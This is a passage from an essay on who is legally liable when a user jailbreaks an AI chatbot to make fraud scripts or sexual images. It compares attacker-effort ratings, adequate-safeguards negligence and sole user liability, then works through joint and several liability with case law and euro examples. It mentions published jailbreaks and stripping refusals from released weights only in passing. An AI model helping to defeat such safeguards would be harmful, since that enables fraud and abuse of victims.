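The best fix is to measure how long a standard attacker needs to jailbreak the model, instead of how long the user in question needed. The American testing company Underwriters Laboratories does this for safes. Some of its ratings mean that skilled testers with a set list of tools could not open the safe in fifteen or thirty minutes of working time, so the rating doesn't depend on the skill of any particular burglar. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements are a step toward a similar standard for AI models.

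But a jailbreak posted on a forum can work for everyone at once, whereas a burglar who cracks one safe doesn't open every other safe of the same model. A chatbot's rating would therefore need constant renewal, and fraud scripts, sexual images and weapons would each need a separate rating. The hours in the rating would then be one way of deciding whether the company's safeguards were good enough, rather than a measure of the user's effort.

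### Adequate safeguards

A second position is that the company should be liable only if its safeguards were inadequate and the harm followed from that. It would then be liable even if the user worked for thirty hours, but it would owe nothing if a user got past adequate safeguards in a minute by luck.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe how American judges would decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Breaking a safety law is strong evidence of carelessness, and so is ignoring the industry's own standards. Following the regulations is usually necessary but not enough. In one of their examples, a company releases a powerful system without testing how people could misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. They stipulate that the criminal could not have built the worm without the system, and that reasonable safeguards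 would have prevented it. The user's effort matters to whether safeguards would have worked, since someone willing to spend thirty hours might have defeated reasonable ones too.

This approach works for the published jailbreak because it requires the company to do more once the method is known. It treats the expert's and the novice's victims alike, and it counts the forgotten unfiltered model against its owner. It also works for the altered model if the court looks at the decision to publish the weights. A developer may have been careless at the time of release if it had trained the model on sexual pictures and anyone could remove the refusals in an afternoon.

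The main objection is uncertainty. In 2018, Siva Kumar et al. wrote that courts had no industry standard for telling careless machine learning from responsible work. That is still largely true for bank scripts and pictures of colleagues. Judges would also look at each case after the harm, when the missing precaution seems obvious.

A practical difficulty may matter more to most victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank details have been stolen may never find out that AI was involved. The pensioner heard a voice on the telephone. Unless the police seize the caller's computer, nobody will know that a chatbot wrote the script, and no court will consider its safeguards.

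The company's failure also does not excuse the user. Rane cites a Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, as an example of jurors rejecting a company's attempt to blame the human. Tesla had argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury held Tesla liable in August 2025, but assigned it only a third of the responsibility and the driver two-thirds. A jury would presumably be harsher on a fraudster than on a careless driver.

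### The user alone

On a third view, the user should bear all the responsibility, because only the user wanted the harm. If companies had to pay for what criminals do with their products, they would raise prices, refuse more requests and check more people's identities, which would make the service worse for millions of people who never jailbreak anything. Some American courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability partly because of similar worries about the effect on society.

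This rule is nearly right for criminal guilt, since a manager is guilty of the fraud only in the unusual case of intentional help. It is much less attractive for compensation. Fraudsters already risk prison, so making them solely liable for the money will hardly deter them further, whereas a company that has to pay may fix its filter. Many fraudsters also have no money left by the time of the judgment.

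Sole user responsibility is also hard to defend for services that exist to cause harm. Everyone who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a colleague does so deliberately, so a strict version of the rule would let the app's owners keep the profits and pay no damages. Most supporters of the rule would presumably make an exception for such an app. They might then make another for an ordinary image service whose managers know that half its output is of this kind, and perhaps another for managers who took care not to find out. To decide whether an exception applied, a judge would have to examine what the company knew and did, which is again the inquiry into safeguards.

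The adequate-safeguards approach therefore seems the best of the three for deciding compensation. It needs a supplement for cases where the safeguards weren't the problem, as when a company advertises a service for illegal pictures. The effort a jailbreak took is still evidence of whether the safeguards were adequate, though how much it counts depends on what made the jailbreak easy or hard.

### Who pays the 20,000 euros

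Suppose a court finds that the company was careless and is liable to the pensioner, and assigns 80% of the responsibility to the user and 20% to the company. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), two American scholars of tort law, warn against jumping straight to such percentages. They argue that when one person's carelessness enables another's wrong, the third Restatement partly reduces questions about duty and causation to questions of dividing damages, and that the decided cases do not support this. Their warning applies well to jailbreaks, because jurors who get a form with a space for the company's percentage may be tempted to write in a small number even if the company had no duty to the victim.

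If the user can pay, the user ends up paying 16,000 euros and the company 4,000. If the user is insolvent, the result depends on the rule for parties liable for the same loss.

Under several liability, the company and the user each owe only their own share. The pensioner gets 4,000 euros from the company and loses the other 16,000 because the user has no money. Under joint and several liability, the pensioner can demand the full 20,000 from either of them. The company pays all of it and has a claim for 16,000 euros that the user can't pay.

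Now suppose that the user's thirty hours persuade the court to change the shares to 95% and 5%. The company's final cost changes as follows:

| | Company's share 20% | Company's share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| User can pay, under either rule | 4,000 euros | 1,000 euros |
| User insolvent, several liability | 4,000 euros | 1,000 euros |
| User insolvent, joint and several liability | 20,000 euros | 20,000 euros |

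If the user is insolvent and liability is joint and several, the user's jailbreak effort can save the company money only by helping to show that the company was not liable at all. A slightly careless company pays 20,000 euros, while one that was just careful enough pays nothing. This is harsh on the slightly careless company, but somebody has to bear the 16,000 euros that the fraudster cannot pay, and the company was at fault while the pensioner was not. The company can also insure against such losses or spread them over its customers.

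American states disagree about which rule to use. Indiana's *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, reproduced on FindLaw, shows how little several liability may give a victim. In 2005 a man robbed and murdered James Santelli in his Indianapolis motel room. The motel's owner had hired the murderer as a maintenance man about a month earlier, without asking about his criminal record, and given him a master keycard. The man walked off the job after two days, and the owner never took back or deactivated the card, though nobody established whether the murderer had used it to get in.

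The jury set the damages at 2.07 million dollars. It assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli, so the family's award was 41,400 dollars. With the same 2%, the pensioner would get 400 euros from the chatbot company. The trial judge found the jury's division of fault against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the percentages. Indiana's Supreme Court upheld that order in 2013.

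Santelli's estate also asked for a different rule, section 14 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Under that rule, someone liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The motel's owner would have owed the murderer's 97% in addition to his own 2%. The chatbot company would owe the pensioner its own 4,000 euros plus the fraudster's 16,000 if its duty was to guard against this kind of fraud.

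The best argument for section 14 is that a criminal's guilt should not reduce the liability of the person who was supposed to stop the criminal. Otherwise, the worse the crime, the smaller the careless person's share. A company that failed to stop a fraudster from robbing a pensioner would pay less than one that failed to stop a careless user from causing the same loss. Section 14 also fits the cases about unlocked doors and prisoners, in which judges refused to let defendants rely on the very act they should have prevented.

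Indiana's Supreme Court nevertheless rejected it. The state's legislature had abolished joint and several liability for such claims, told juries to count intentional wrongs as fault, and barred defendants from recovering money from one another. The judges thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the murderer's share with no right to claim it back. They cited courts in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota that had also refused to impose joint liability. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee, by contrast, have refused to let a careless defendant shift fault to a criminal whose act was the foreseeable result of the carelessness.

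Even in Indiana, a jury need not assign the criminal the larger share of fault. The judges pointed to an earlier case in which a jury had put more of the fault on the owner of the premises than on the attacker, because the attack could not have happened if the owner had kept the attacker out. A jury could take a similar view of an image service that left a published jailbreak working for six months. The fact that the user only had to copy the jailbreak would then count against the company, as evidence of how easily it could have prevented the picture.

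According to *Solidary Obligations* (Meier, 2012), all European legal systems have a form of liability that lets a creditor claim the full sum from any one of several debtors, which generally favours the victim. In Germany, though, the pensioner first has to overcome the rule that ordinary negligence claims do not cover purely financial loss. One way would be to prove that a manager intentionally helped the fraudster. Section 830 of the Civil Code, translated on LawEuro (2021), makes people who commit a wrong, and their accessories, jointly responsible for the whole damage. A company generally answers for its senior managers' wrongs. The company could therefore owe 20,000 euros or nothing depending on whether a manager accepted the risk, which the user's effort may help to show.

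After one debtor has paid, the debtors settle up among themselves. Under section 426, as translated in LawEuro's *Division 7. More than one obligor and obligee* (2021), they owe equal shares unless something else determines the division. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's lecture notes, *Regress*, explain that a court can borrow the rule for victims who contribute to their own loss and weigh each debtor's causal role and fault, so the fraudster would owe more than half. A German court might well put the entire loss on a deliberate fraudster, which would give the company a claim for all 20,000 euros, though the claim would be worth nothing if the fraudster were insolvent.

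If the other debtors cannot collect one debtor's share, they must cover it themselves under section 426. Suppose the chatbot's operator and the model's developer are separate companies, both liable with the fraudster for a loss of 20,000 euros. The fraudster's share is 80%, the operator's 15% and the developer's 5%. If the fraudster's 16,000 euros cannot be collected, the two companies would normally split it in proportion to their own shares, three to one. The operator would end up paying 15,000 euros in total and the developer 5,000. The user's effort might affect how the two companies divide the loss, for instance if the operator ignored hundreds of refused requests that the developer never saw.

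English courts also let the pensioner recover the full sum from any defendant who is liable for the whole loss. Under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, whoever has paid can then recover from the others an amount the court finds "just and equitable having regard to the extent of that person's responsibility". The court can excuse someone from contributing or order a full indemnity, so it too could make the fraudster bear the whole loss. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* reports that the Court of Appeal gives most weight to responsibility for the damage itself, and only a limited role to conduct that did not cause it. The thirty hours would count because they produced the script. If the fraudster later lied to the police, that would count for much less.

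A 2009 High Court case shows that this right may be worth little in practice. A valuer fraudulently valued a commercial property at 16 million pounds when it was worth about 1.3 to 1.5 million. A building society lent 11.5 million on it, and its solicitors missed signs of the fraud. The solicitors settled with the lender for about 5.6 million and sought a contribution from the valuer's firm. Estates Gazette's *Nationwide Building Society v Dunlop Haywards Ltd and another* reports that the claim succeeded. But the firm was in liquidation, with no assets except some legal claims of uncertain value, and the judge remarked that the exercise might prove academic (High Court of Justice's *Nationwide Building Society v Dunlop Haywards (DHL) Ltd* (2009)).

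The judge also held that the solicitors should not share losses that the lender could recover only because the valuer had been dishonest. Fraudsters must pay even for unforeseeable losses, and cannot reduce the damages by blaming the victim's carelessness. A defendant who was merely careless does not owe unforeseeable losses and can have the damages reduced if the victim was careless too. If the pensioner unforeseeably lost another 5,000 euros, only the fraudster would owe it. If the pensioner had carelessly read out a password and a judge put the pensioner's share of responsibility at 10%, the company would owe at most 18,000 euros, while the fraudster would still owe the full 20,000.

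In a preliminary paper, the New Zealand Law Commission recommended a compromise for that last situation. Where victims are partly at fault, courts should be able to spread an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else, including the victim. Suppose the fraudster's share is 72%, the company's 18% and the pensioner's 10%. If the court spread the fraudster's share in proportion to the other two, the company would pay about 12,860 euros of the 20,000-euro loss and the pensioner would bear about 7,140. The company would pay 3,600 euros under several liability and 18,000 under full joint and several liability. If the pensioner did nothing wrong, the compromise makes no difference, and the company pays all 20,000 euros.
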